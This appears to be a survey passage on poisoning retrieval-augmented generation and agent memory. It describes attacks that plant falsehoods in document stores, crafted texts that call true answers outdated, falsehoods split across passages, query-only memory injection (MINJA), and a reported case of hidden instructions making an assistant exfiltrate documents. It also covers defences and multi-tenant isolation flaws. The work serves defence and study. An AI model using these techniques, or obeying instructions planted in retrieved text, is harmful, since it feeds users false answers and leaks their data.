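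Each planted text must rank among the k passages fetched for the target question (the retrieval condition) and lead a model that reads it to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). A text that only repeated the question would rank very high but wouldn't contain that answer, so Zou and colleagues join two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the falsehood in plausible prose. An attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model can use the question itself as the first part.

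The attack planted five texts per question and succeeded about 90% of the time. Its success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, where the store held 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of that store, but their share hardly matters because the model reads only the few passages that the service fetches. If it fetches five, all of them can be planted texts. The attacker's texts only have to outrank the legitimate passages on one subject.

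Zou and colleagues suggest that attackers could plant texts by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages or working inside the target company. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The device supplier could plant texts more easily if the common library already accepts its manuals.

### One text instead of five

Five texts that all make the same false claim may be hard to plant and easy to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore designed CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. They checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. A single planted text would usually still compete with some genuine relevant passages.

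CorruptRAG counters documents that give the true answer by planting a text that mentions that answer, dismisses it as outdated, and states that newer information supports a false one. The attack exploits a model's tendency to prefer the more recent of two conflicting documents, which is often the right choice. The attacker has to know the true answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

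The attack has two versions. CorruptRAG-AS fills in a fixed template, and CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the filled-in template as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions the attacker didn't anticipate.

### More true texts, weaker attacks

Several of the same researchers then tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under common conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). They used five sets of questions and made two expanded versions of each store by adding more texts that supported the correct answers. The model was GPT-4o-mini, k was 5, and each kind of attack had 100 target questions. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions.

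| Attack | What the attacker wants | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no knowledge of the embedding model | A chosen answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | A chosen answer | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | A chosen answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Prompt injection, with the embedding model known | A chosen answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| JamInject | A refusal to answer | 85% | 3% | 2% |
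| AgentPoison | A refusal when a trigger appears | 99% | 5% | 3% |

PoisonedRAG's 62% is well below its original 97%, which the benchmark team attributes to the use of a different model.

For most questions, the original store returned only one correct text, so the planted texts had little competition. Adding correct texts pushed many of the planted ones out of the top five. For PoisonedRAG, the planted share of the fetched passages fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. Even at 48%, the attack succeeded only 11% of the time, so the model seems to have mostly given the correct answer when it received both kinds of text. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded much more often with a slightly smaller share of the passages, presumably because it gives the model a reason to disregard the others. It still succeeded 44% of the time in the largest version of MS MARCO, a store of web pages.

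These results are less informative about CorruptRAG's main selling point, which is that it needs only one planted text per question. The benchmark's retrieval scores for the attack are possible only with five, so they don't show how effective a single text is.

Fetching more passages didn't help in the original store, because most of the extra passages were irrelevant. The attacks were less effective in longer conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns, and in systems that skip retrieval when the model doesn't need it. They still worked on agents that retrieve records of their past work.

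Most of the defences did little against planted falsehoods. Rewording the user's question left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 62%, and two detectors that look for statistically odd texts lowered it by at most two points. RobustRAG, which makes the model answer from each passage separately, halved it to 31%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system uses the remaining text, cut it to 5%.

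### Ranking the passages a second time

Many commercial systems also use a reranker, which these experiments left out. A retriever compares two vectors computed separately, one for the question and one for a passage, which is fast but crude. A reranker processes the question and passage together and scores the pair. The retriever might fetch 100 candidates, and the reranker then picks the best five.

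In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. They also attached the user's question to every candidate text, so that a planted text gained no advantage by containing it. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five planted texts per question. The last two rows are the team's own attacks.

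| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no knowledge of the embedding model | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| P²A | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| P³A | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The reranker also improved ordinary accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%, so providers have good reason to use one even apart from security. The reranker was best at rejecting CorruptRAG-AS, whose template reads like several unrelated sentences joined together.

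P²A has a language model write the falsehood as a focused, confident reference article, the kind of passage that rerankers are trained to score highly. P³A then uses the reranker's own weights to alter about 1% of the characters and raise the score further. An attacker without those weights could tune the text on a public reranker instead. On another question set, texts tuned for one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against it and 65.8% of the time against a different one.

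P³A succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions with only one planted text. This is stronger evidence than the CorruptRAG figures that a single document can be enough. Against TrustRAG, which had done very well in the benchmark, P³A still succeeded 48.0% of the time. However, the models that wrote the answers in the main tests were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the larger models that many commercial services use.

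### Removing passages that agree too closely

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of planted texts that support the same falsehood. Such texts tend to resemble each other more than honest texts do. In 896 of 900 combinations of question and attack, the planted texts were closer to one another than to the honest ones.

GuardRAG fetches ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters of similar passages. It then gives each cluster of three or more passages a score:

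suspicion = r × log(n + 1) / s

Here r is the similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, n is the number of passages in the cluster, and s is their average distance from the centre. GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score before the model answers.

The next table gives PoisonedRAG's success rates with five planted texts among the ten candidates.

| Model | Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
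|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | None | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | None | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B | GuardRAG | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | GuardRAG | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GuardRAG | 3% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | GuardRAG | 0% | 0% | 6% |

GuardRAG needs no extra calls to the language model, so it adds fairly little computation. But it always deletes the most suspicious cluster that is large enough, even if nobody has attacked the store. When Jiao and colleagues added honest passages that said the same thing in different words, accuracy without an attack fell from 90% to 72%. Extra honest passages protected the expanded stores in the benchmark, and GuardRAG could remove that protection.

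GuardRAG also can't remove a single planted text that resembles nothing else, because it needs a cluster of at least three. An attacker who plants five texts can make them less alike. When Jiao and colleagues wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the defence to choose five, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% when GuardRAG was off. I expect combining GuardRAG with a reranker would protect a provider better than either alone, but neither study tested the combination.

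### Newer models and divided falsehoods

Without a defence, GPT-4o resisted PoisonedRAG much better than Llama-2-13B. The models also differ in size and training, so the gap can't be attributed to age alone. The benchmark also found large differences among ten more recent models, with Anthropic's Claude clearly the most resistant. A provider can therefore reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully.

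Jiao and colleagues report results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only with GuardRAG switched on, so how well these models resist on their own is unknown. One result also suggests that the usual scoring method can overstate how often attacks succeed, because it counts a model as fooled even when the model mentions a false claim in order to reject it. Against an attack called POISONCRAFT, GPT-5 had a 13% attack success rate on Natural Questions and 99% accuracy. Both figures count any answer that contains the relevant phrase, so at least 12% of the answers must have contained both the true answer and the false one.

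Stronger models may be easier to fool in another way. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a falsehood between two texts. Suppose the hospital asks which pump its regulator recommends. One planted text says that the supplier's pump won a safety award, and another says that the regulator recommends the pump that won the award. Neither text contains the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it.

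With two planted texts among ten passages, this attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions with Gemini-2.0-Flash and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B, probably because the larger model is better at combining facts. The 88% rate requires the attacker to try up to 25 wordings per question on the target system before planting anything. With one standard wording for all questions, the rate on Gemini was 50%.

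### How far laboratory stores resemble real ones

The laboratory stores are large enough to be realistic. HotpotQA's has 5.2 million texts and MS MARCO's has 8.8 million, more than many companies would put in a shared library. They are less realistic in how little honest text they contain on each question. A hospital's store might hold dozens of passages about a common drug, which would make it more like the benchmark's expanded versions. But the manufacturer may have written nearly everything in the store about a little-known pump, in which case even tests on the original versions could understate the risk.

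The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the question. The exact wording is usually unnecessary, because a reworded question tends to have a similar vector. In *InceptionRAG*, the system fetched both planted texts for an average of 99.9% of reworded questions. Guessing which subjects people will ask about is harder, though a supplier can safely assume that someone will ask about its own products.

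Researchers put the planted texts straight into the store, so their success rates leave out the chance that a moderator rejects a document or a Wikipedia editor reverts a change. A real service may also have access rules that limit which tenants a document can reach. Most of the test questions have short factual answers, and checking whether a model names the wrong county is much easier than measuring whether a slanted manual has made a long comparison of two pumps slightly unfair.

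### Answering from each passage and taking a vote

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe RobustRAG, which limits how much each planted text can affect the answer instead of trying to recognise planted texts. The model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage, and the system combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote.

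Suppose the service fetches ten honest passages, of which eight lead to answer A and two to answer B. In the worst case, each planted passage replaces one that supported A and votes for B:

| Planted passages | Votes for A | Votes for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | A wins |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | A wins |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | A wins |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | No guarantee |

The answer is safe if its lead among the untouched passages is greater than the number of planted ones. With two planted passages, the eight untouched ones split 6 to 2, and the lead of four is large enough. With three, the seven untouched ones split 5 to 2, and the lead of three is too small to guarantee the answer. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

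Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and asks the model to reply using only the common ones. Another version has the model predict the next token from each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities for each token. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total, so a planted passage also has limited influence in this version.

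Xiang and colleagues calculated that, with one planted passage among ten, a correct answer was guaranteed for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of questions requiring short written answers. An attack would not necessarily succeed on the remaining questions. In tests with one planted passage, RobustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on one question set from 80% to 15%.

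For short answers, the drop in ordinary accuracy was usually close to zero and at most seven percentage points. Longer texts were affected more. When one model wrote short biographies, its quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version.

Estimates of the added computing time vary. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 100 questions took 25.3 minutes instead of 3.4, about 7.5 times as long.

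Voting doesn't help much once the attacker controls half the votes. Jiao and colleagues found that, with five of ten passages planted, RobustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 40% to 30% on Natural Questions but raised it from 23% to 37% on MS MARCO. These results don't contradict RobustRAG's theoretical guarantee, which no longer applied with that many planted passages.

A provider of a common library could keep more questions within the guarantee by using at most one of the ten passages from each contributor. The supplier would then have at most one vote, however many manuals it uploaded. As with limits on ratings, this would work only if the supplier couldn't easily open more accounts.

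### Questions that need several passages

Suppose a nurse asks which wards use a pump that the manufacturer recalled in March. The recall notice names the pump, and an inventory lists the wards that use it. A model that reads each document separately can't answer from either one.

Keeping passages separate stops a falsehood divided among them, but it also prevents honest reasoning that combines facts from several passages. *InceptionRAG* tested a vote among separate passages as a defence against its own attack. The vote reduced the attack's success and noticeably lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from more than one passage.

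RobustRAG can instead give the model small groups of passages. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss of accuracy, but ten passages make only four such groups. If two groups contained a planted passage, the other two could lead by at most two votes, which isn't enough for a guarantee. The grouping also doesn't ensure that the recall notice and the inventory end up in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each, but leave this for future work.

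### Tracing a bad answer to its document

When someone notices a false answer, the provider has far fewer possible sources to check in a retrieval system than in a poisoned model. If it recorded which passages the model received, it has to examine only those five or ten, rather than millions of documents or a whole training set.

The provider can try to trace a false answer to a planted text by removing one retrieved passage, asking again and checking whether the answer changes. This should find a single planted text, but it can fail when five texts repeat the same falsehood, because the other four still support it. The provider would then have to remove passages in groups. Ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations, so a full search is feasible for one important complaint but not for every answer. RobustRAG makes tracing easier because the provider can see which passages led to the false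 answer.

Another method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which passages are to blame. *InceptionRAG* used it as a filter before the model answered. With two planted texts among ten passages, the filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 32.3% to 9.2%, but the attack that divides a falsehood between two passages still succeeded 48% of the time, down from 88%. Neither passage states the false answer, so a judge looking for one that does won't find it. Removing either passage should break the chain of reasoning, so the simple removal test might do better here, though *InceptionRAG* didn't try it.

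Once the provider has found the planted document, it can delete the document and check what else the same contributor uploaded. It also has to clear cached answers that relied on the document. The retrieval records show which other questions brought up the document, so the provider can warn customers who may have acted on a false answer.

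## Keeping customers' documents apart in one retrieval service

A provider can limit poisoning by restricting each customer's searches to documents that the customer has permission to see, so that a planted document reaches fewer customers. Unlike deleting the document, this helps even before anyone has noticed a false answer. Companies mostly want this kind of data isolation to keep their own files confidential.

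### Relevance and permission

Similarity search ranks passages only by relevance, because a passage's vector does not record who owns it. If the hospital and the insurer both keep notes on the same pump in one store, the insurer's notes may be the closest match to the hospital's question.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. A safe search, in their definition, returns document d to user u, who asks question q, only if

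relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the lowest relevance score that the service accepts, and P is the permission policy. A better embedding model or a reranker improves the relevance test but not the permission test. The language model can't enforce permissions either, because it may repeat anything in its input. The server therefore has to check permission before any passage reaches the model.

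Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, describe a version of this in OGX, an open-source framework for AI services. When a document arrives, the server labels it with its owner's attributes, such as team or project, and every passage cut from it gets the same label. When a user asks a question, the server identifies them from their login and compares their attributes with the label. The server refuses access unless a rule grants it. All the tenants can then share one language model.

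### The OGX experiments

The tests used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each on partly overlapping subjects. Arceo and Narsing switched the permission test on and off. They also varied whether the customer's own program (the client) or the provider's server ran the loop of searches and model calls. They tested each of the four combinations with 300 legitimate questions, 300 probes in which one tenant asked for another's documents, and 90 probes with injected instructions, such as a user's claim to have a different role.

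| What they measured | Without the permission test | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that returned another tenant's text | 98% to 100% | 0% |
| Injection probes that returned another tenant's text | 80% (client), 62% (server) | 0% |
| Added delay per search | None | About 19 milliseconds |
| Requests per second, with 25 running at once | 5.4 (client), 2.2 (server) | 4.2 (client), 2.6 (server) |
| Share of returned passages that were relevant | 20% | 43% |
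| Share of relevant passages found among 50,000, when filtering after the search | Not reported | 0.2% |

The figure of 98% to 100% is not very surprising, because the probes asked for documents that were in the store and nothing stopped the search from returning them. It doesn't estimate how often real companies leak data, but it does show that an attacker needs no skill. Plain questions worked better than injected instructions, probably because the extra text made a question less similar to the documents.

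With the permission test on, injection failed because the model never received documents the user wasn't permitted to read. The model was no better at resisting instructions. This result covers only instructions from the user. An instruction hidden in a document that the user may read would pass the permission test.

The probes also did not include attempts to forge a login or tamper with the filter. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that the login system identifies the tenant correctly, that ownership labels are right and don't change, and that the database applies the filter faithfully.

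The 19-millisecond delay, about 14 of which went to checking the login, is small compared with the time the model took to answer, which was 3 to 7 seconds through a commercial service and about 0.45 seconds on the team's own hardware. Running the whole loop on the server added much more delay, about 3 seconds per question. The client version also leaked nothing as long as the client called the filtered search, but a tampered client could call an unfiltered one and get everything. A provider could probably avoid most of the 3-second delay by offering only the filtered search and letting the client run the rest of the loop.

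Arceo and Narsing measured the quality of retrieval, not of finished answers. In a test on artificial vectors, where different tenants' passages were about 95% similar, filtering out other tenants' text raised the share of returned passages that were relevant from 20% to 43%. The search found every relevant passage with or without the filter, so the share rose only because the filtered list was shorter. The more useful gain was in ranking, since a relevant passage always came first when the filter was used.

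### Five results, four of them someone else's

Suppose a nurse at the hospital asks why a pump's alarm sounds after a battery change, and the service fetches the five closest passages from a store that three tenants share.

| Rank | Similarity | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Insurer |
| 2 | 0.94 | Device supplier |
| 3 | 0.92 | Hospital |
| 4 | 0.91 | Insurer |
| 5 | 0.90 | Device supplier |

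If the service filters after the search, it discards the four passages that belong to other customers and the model answers from the one that remains, even if the hospital has four more good passages at ranks 6 to 9. If a programmer forgets the filter, the model receives all five passages and the nurse may see text from the other customers' four. If the service filters before the search, it compares the question only with the hospital's passages and returns the best five.

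A service that filters out other tenants' passages after searching can fetch extra passages to replace those it discards. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many as they needed. This found every relevant passage in a store of 100, but only 10% of them in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. The share found was inversely proportional to the size of the store, probably because the data was artificial and other tenants' passages matched the question as well as the tenant's own. A hospital that shares a store with law firms would lose much less, but one that shares it with 50 other hospitals might not.

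Filtering after the search also lets a hostile tenant affect another tenant's answers. The device supplier could fill its own area with hundreds of passages that resemble the hospital's likely questions. These would take all the places in the search results, the filter would discard them, and the hospital's model would receive nothing. The supplier couldn't choose the answer this way, but it would still violate non-interference as Goguen and Meseguer define it. Arceo and Narsing didn't test this attack, but their result for large stores shows that harmless documents can have the same effect.

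### Three designs and how they fail

| Design | Strength | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each tenant | Strongest, because a search can't return what its store doesn't contain | Highest, because the provider runs and updates every store | The application opens the wrong store, or someone steals a store's password |
| One store, filtered before the search | Strong if every search carries the right filter | Low | A missing filter, or one that a user can alter |
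| One store, filtered after the search | Equally good at stopping reading, but other tenants can crowd out results | Low at first, then lost passages as the store grows | A missing filter, or too few passages left |

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested a system in which a human resources department and a finance department had separate stores and containers. No attack prompt obtained the other department's data. The paper also examined stolen database passwords and shared log files, which are the more likely weak points once the stores are separate. The machines that hold the stores also need to be separated.

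The cost of this design is less certain than its strength. Arceo and Narsing argue that copying everything for each tenant multiplies the number of model servers by the number of tenants, so 50 tenants using 4 models would need 200 servers instead of 4, but they didn't measure this cost. A provider could instead give each tenant a separate document index and run one shared model, which is much cheaper. In their ranking test, a separate index per tenant did as well as the filtered store.

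When a service filters one shared store before searching it, keeping vectors and permissions in the same database helps. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared this with the common arrangement of a vector database, a separate permissions database and a cache. On 50,000 documents, searches restricted to one tenant took 74% less time in the single database and leaked nothing. The single database also removed the period when two copies of the records can disagree, during which a service could keep serving a document after its owner had withdrawn access.

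### Broken filters in real products

ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, has separate tenants, but HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that its code skipped the tenant check whenever a request included a collection's identifier. Any logged-in user who knew the identifier could read, add, change or delete documents in another tenant's collection. A comment in the code justified skipping the check because the identifier was already unique, but a unique identifier doesn't establish that the user has permission to access the collection.

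HiddenLayer, a security company, found the same flaw in the code behind Chroma Cloud, the hosted version. It reported no attacks on real customers. HiddenLayer tried to reach the developers four times between February and April but got no reply. The latest versions were still vulnerable when it published its findings in June.

An older interface to the same database had a related flaw. According to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), this interface never passed the requested tenant's identity to the permission system, and operators couldn't switch the interface off. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* notes that an attacker would need a valid login, which gives some protection against outsiders but not against a hostile tenant, who already has one.

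Other products failed in different places:

- Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, inserted users' text into the permission filter without cleaning it. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) explains that users could therefore rewrite the filter's logic and reach documents they had no right to see. Newer versions fix this. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* found the same weakness in commands that delete records.
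- LobeChat, a chat application, left the user check out of its document search altogether, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-59098*. An attacker had to supply the identifier of the victim's file.
- Dify, a platform for building AI applications, let any user of its console preview any document, as SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* (2026) reports. A perfect search filter wouldn't have helped, because the preview function didn't use the search.

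Asana, which makes project-management software, had a failure of this kind in live use. On 1 May 2025 it released a connector that let AI models read customers' projects, and on 4 June it found a bug and took the connector offline. Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed their information to users in other organisations (notice quoted in UpGuard, 2025). It said about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), and it found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug. The connector needed the same permission test as a similarity search.

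These cases are better evidence about isolation than the 0% figure in the OGX experiments. In most of the cases, the developers meant to keep customers apart, but one route to the data lacked the access check or applied it wrongly. Separate stores would have contained many of these mistakes, but they would not protect customers if the program let users choose which store to open.

### How a reading rule limits poisoning

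A planted document can affect an answer only if the service retrieves it, and the service retrieves it only for people with permission. The same policy P therefore does two jobs:

P(supplier, hospital's document) = deny keeps the hospital's secrets.

P(hospital, supplier's document) = deny keeps the supplier's text out of the hospital's answers.

Suppose a service has 200 tenants with 50 users each. One planted document can reach all 10,000 users if the store has no permissions, but only the uploading tenant's 50 users if a filter isolates each tenant's documents. The filter doesn't check whether a document is true, so an attack such as PoisonedRAG could work just as well on those 50.

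Protecting owners' secrets does not protect other tenants' answers when owners can share documents freely. A supplier that makes its own manual readable by everyone reveals nobody's secrets, but the manual can then influence every other tenant's answers. To prevent this, the service needs consent from the recipient as well as the owner. The ChromaDB flaws also put answers at risk because they let an attacker write as well as read. The supplier could have put a false manual into the hospital's collection, where it would look like the hospital's document and pass every later check.

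### What isolation leaves open

A hospital employee with permission to upload documents can poison the answers that every colleague searching the same collection receives. The hospital can reduce the damage by dividing its documents further, for instance by ward, but nurses who need the pharmacy's guidelines must still be able to retrieve them.

An honest employee can introduce poisoned text by importing a supplier's brochure, a web page or an email attachment. The server labels the import as the hospital's own, which correctly records who may read it but not who wrote it. A separate label for the original source would let the service rank such text lower or show the reader where it came from.

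Imported text can also contain instructions. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described how hidden instructions made Rovo, an AI assistant for workplace software, send a company's documents to an attacker without the user clicking anything. A similar attack needed one click, and the attacker could obtain only what the deceived user already had permission to open (The Hacker News, 2026). The data left the company even though Rovo's permissions worked. Both attacks stole information instead of changing answers, but an assistant that obeys text in a document could also follow an instruction to recommend a particular pump.

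Isolation also doesn't protect a library that every tenant can search, so there the provider has to rely on the other defences against planted documents.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, warns that staff may change a document's tags by mistake, which can hide an important document or give it the wrong priority. Software can also ignore a correct label. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft's assistant was found in January 2026 to be summarising emails that users had marked confidential. Microsoft said that nobody had seen anything they weren't already authorised to see, because the ordinary access controls had kept working (Windows Report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*).

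A provider can look for missing filters by putting marked test documents in each tenant's store and regularly sending probes like those in the OGX experiments. These probes wouldn't find a real document with the wrong label, because the service would be following its rules when it returned that document. Someone who knows what the document is and who should see it has to check the label.

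## Agents with a memory shared between users

A permission filter on a document store covers uploaded files, but many AI agents also save records of what they did for one request and read similar records back when another arrives. Anyone who gives such an agent a task therefore adds to its memory. If several users share that memory, the agent can read records created by one user's task while working for another.

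### From one user's task to another user's example

A record usually holds the request, the agent's reasoning and the result, such as the code it wrote. Suppose a nurse asks an agent how many pneumonia patients the hospital admitted in March. The agent writes a database query, answers, and saves all three. When a doctor asks about April, the agent finds the closest earlier requests by similarity search, as a retrieval store does, and gives the model

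(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (q_k, R_k), q

Here q is the doctor's request, each q_i is an earlier request, and R_i is the reasoning the agent recorded for it. Models tend to continue patterns they are given, so a good record saves the agent from working out the database again, but a record containing a mistake leads it to repeat that mistake.

When staff curate a document store, people can be allowed to search it without being allowed to add to it, as when a hospital lets a supplier search its manuals. With agent memory, anyone who can query the agent can also add to its records. In *SMSR*, which proposes a defence for such memories, Sharma (2026) adds that the usual separation of data from instructions breaks down because the agent uses its records as examples of how to act.

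Some agents save a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. This gives little protection, since an attacker is also a user and can claim to be satisfied with a harmful result.

### Planting records by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed how someone who can only ask questions and read the answers can plant records that mislead later users. Their attack, MINJA, makes an agent substitute one thing for another, for example by answering questions about patient A with patient B's data. It has four steps:

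1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false reason for looking under patient B.
2. The agent accepts the reason, makes the switch, and saves its own reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the false reason. The agent retrieves its earlier records and keeps making the switch.
4. Eventually the attacker asks a plain question, and the agent still makes the switch. The new record now pairs a normal request with corrupted reasoning.

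A doctor who later asks about patient A will probably ask a question much like that plain one, so the agent retrieves the record and makes the same switch.

The attack was tested on three agents. EHRAgent writes code to query medical records, RAP shops on a simulated website with 1.18 million Amazon products, and the third agent answers multiple-choice exam questions. Each row of the table gives the average result over nine pairs of items that the attack tried to make the agent confuse.

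| Agent and model | What the attack switched | Attack questions that planted the reasoning | Later questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4, MIMIC-III records | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4, eICU records | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent, GPT-4 | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% |
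| Exam agent, GPT-4o | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, planting succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points for the medical and shopping agents, so users would probably not have noticed a general decline, but it fell by ten points for the exam agent.

These agents' memories held few honest records. EHRAgent started with four and the other two with none. Dong and colleagues then mixed the attacker's 15 questions with 50 honest ones (10 with 30 for the exam agent), and none of the honest questions mentioned the target of the attack. More than a fifth of EHRAgent's final memory came from the attacker.

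When the number of honest questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the MIMIC-III records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the other medical database and in the shop. The paper suggests that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, so honest records about other patients compete with the planted ones.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how honest records about the victim affect the attack. With an empty memory, their version of the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When the memory started with six honest records, two of them about the patient under attack, success fell to about 7% and 0%. It rose again to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, because the planted records were again among those retrieved.

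This was a small test, with one pair of patients, one target question and far fewer attack questions than Dong's team used. Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that a real hospital's millions of records would make the attack very hard. Only records close to the victim's question compete with the planted ones, and a newly admitted patient has none. The hostile device supplier would have the same advantage with a pump that nobody had asked about yet.

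MINJA also requires users to share a memory. Dong and colleagues say shared memory is common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. That setting lets OpenAI train on chats but doesn't put one person's saved memories into another's conversation, so it is a poor example. An agent that serves one hospital department or one company's staff is a more likely target.

### Contamination without an attacker

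A shared memory can also spread a choice that was right for the person who made it. Suppose one user tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition, and a colleague who uses "last year" to mean the calendar year gets the wrong count.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested 34 such conventions with GPT-4o. They used EHRAgent's shared memory and a workplace assistant for the messaging service Slack that kept one conversation history for all its users. They sorted the conventions into three kinds and counted how often each kind changed a later user's result. They also had a model rewrite each record before saving it, to keep the reusable content and drop the user's personal choices. Each cell gives the rate without rewriting, then the rate with it.

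| What carried over | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term, such as "last year" | 59% / 28% | 89% / 63% | 83% / 0% |
| A way of processing data, such as rounding costs | 69% / 47% | 67% / 7% | 20% / 7% |
| A working method, such as counting each patient once | 44% / 41% | 64% / 50% | 67% / 7% |
| All conventions | 60% / 41% | 71% / 33% | 57% / 6% |

The researchers designed each convention to cause an error if reused, and tested it on related tasks that the agent otherwise got right, so the rates of 57% to 71% don't estimate how often such errors occur in daily use. The rates do show that an agent is poor at judging when a saved choice applies. In one Slack test, a user agreed that the agent should ignore messages containing links when it counted activity. The agent later ignored those messages for someone who wanted every message counted.

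Rewriting worked well on Slack because the memory held only conversation. EHRAgent's records also contain code, which the rewriting left mostly unchanged, so a rounding rule could be removed from the description but remain in the program. A better tool might remove that rule from the code too, since it sits in one line, but a working method would be harder to remove because it shapes the whole program.

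Most of the errors were hard to spot. On eICU without rewriting, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could at least tell that something had gone wrong.

### One poisoned tool result in five kinds of memory

An attacker may not need an account. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious instruction in something an agent read while working, such as a message. Without intervening again, they followed the instruction through later sessions to see whether the agent saved it, retrieved it and acted on it.

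The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems on 93 sequences of tasks, each from a single area (office, travel, banking or Slack). In the table, "saved" is a share of the sequences, and the other columns are shares of all later tasks. For the last column, a language model had improved the wording of the instruction for each memory system by trial and error in a separate practice environment.

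| Memory system | What it keeps | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 97.8% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | A core memory that the agent always sees, plus searchable archives | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
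| Graphiti | A network of facts and the sessions behind them | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

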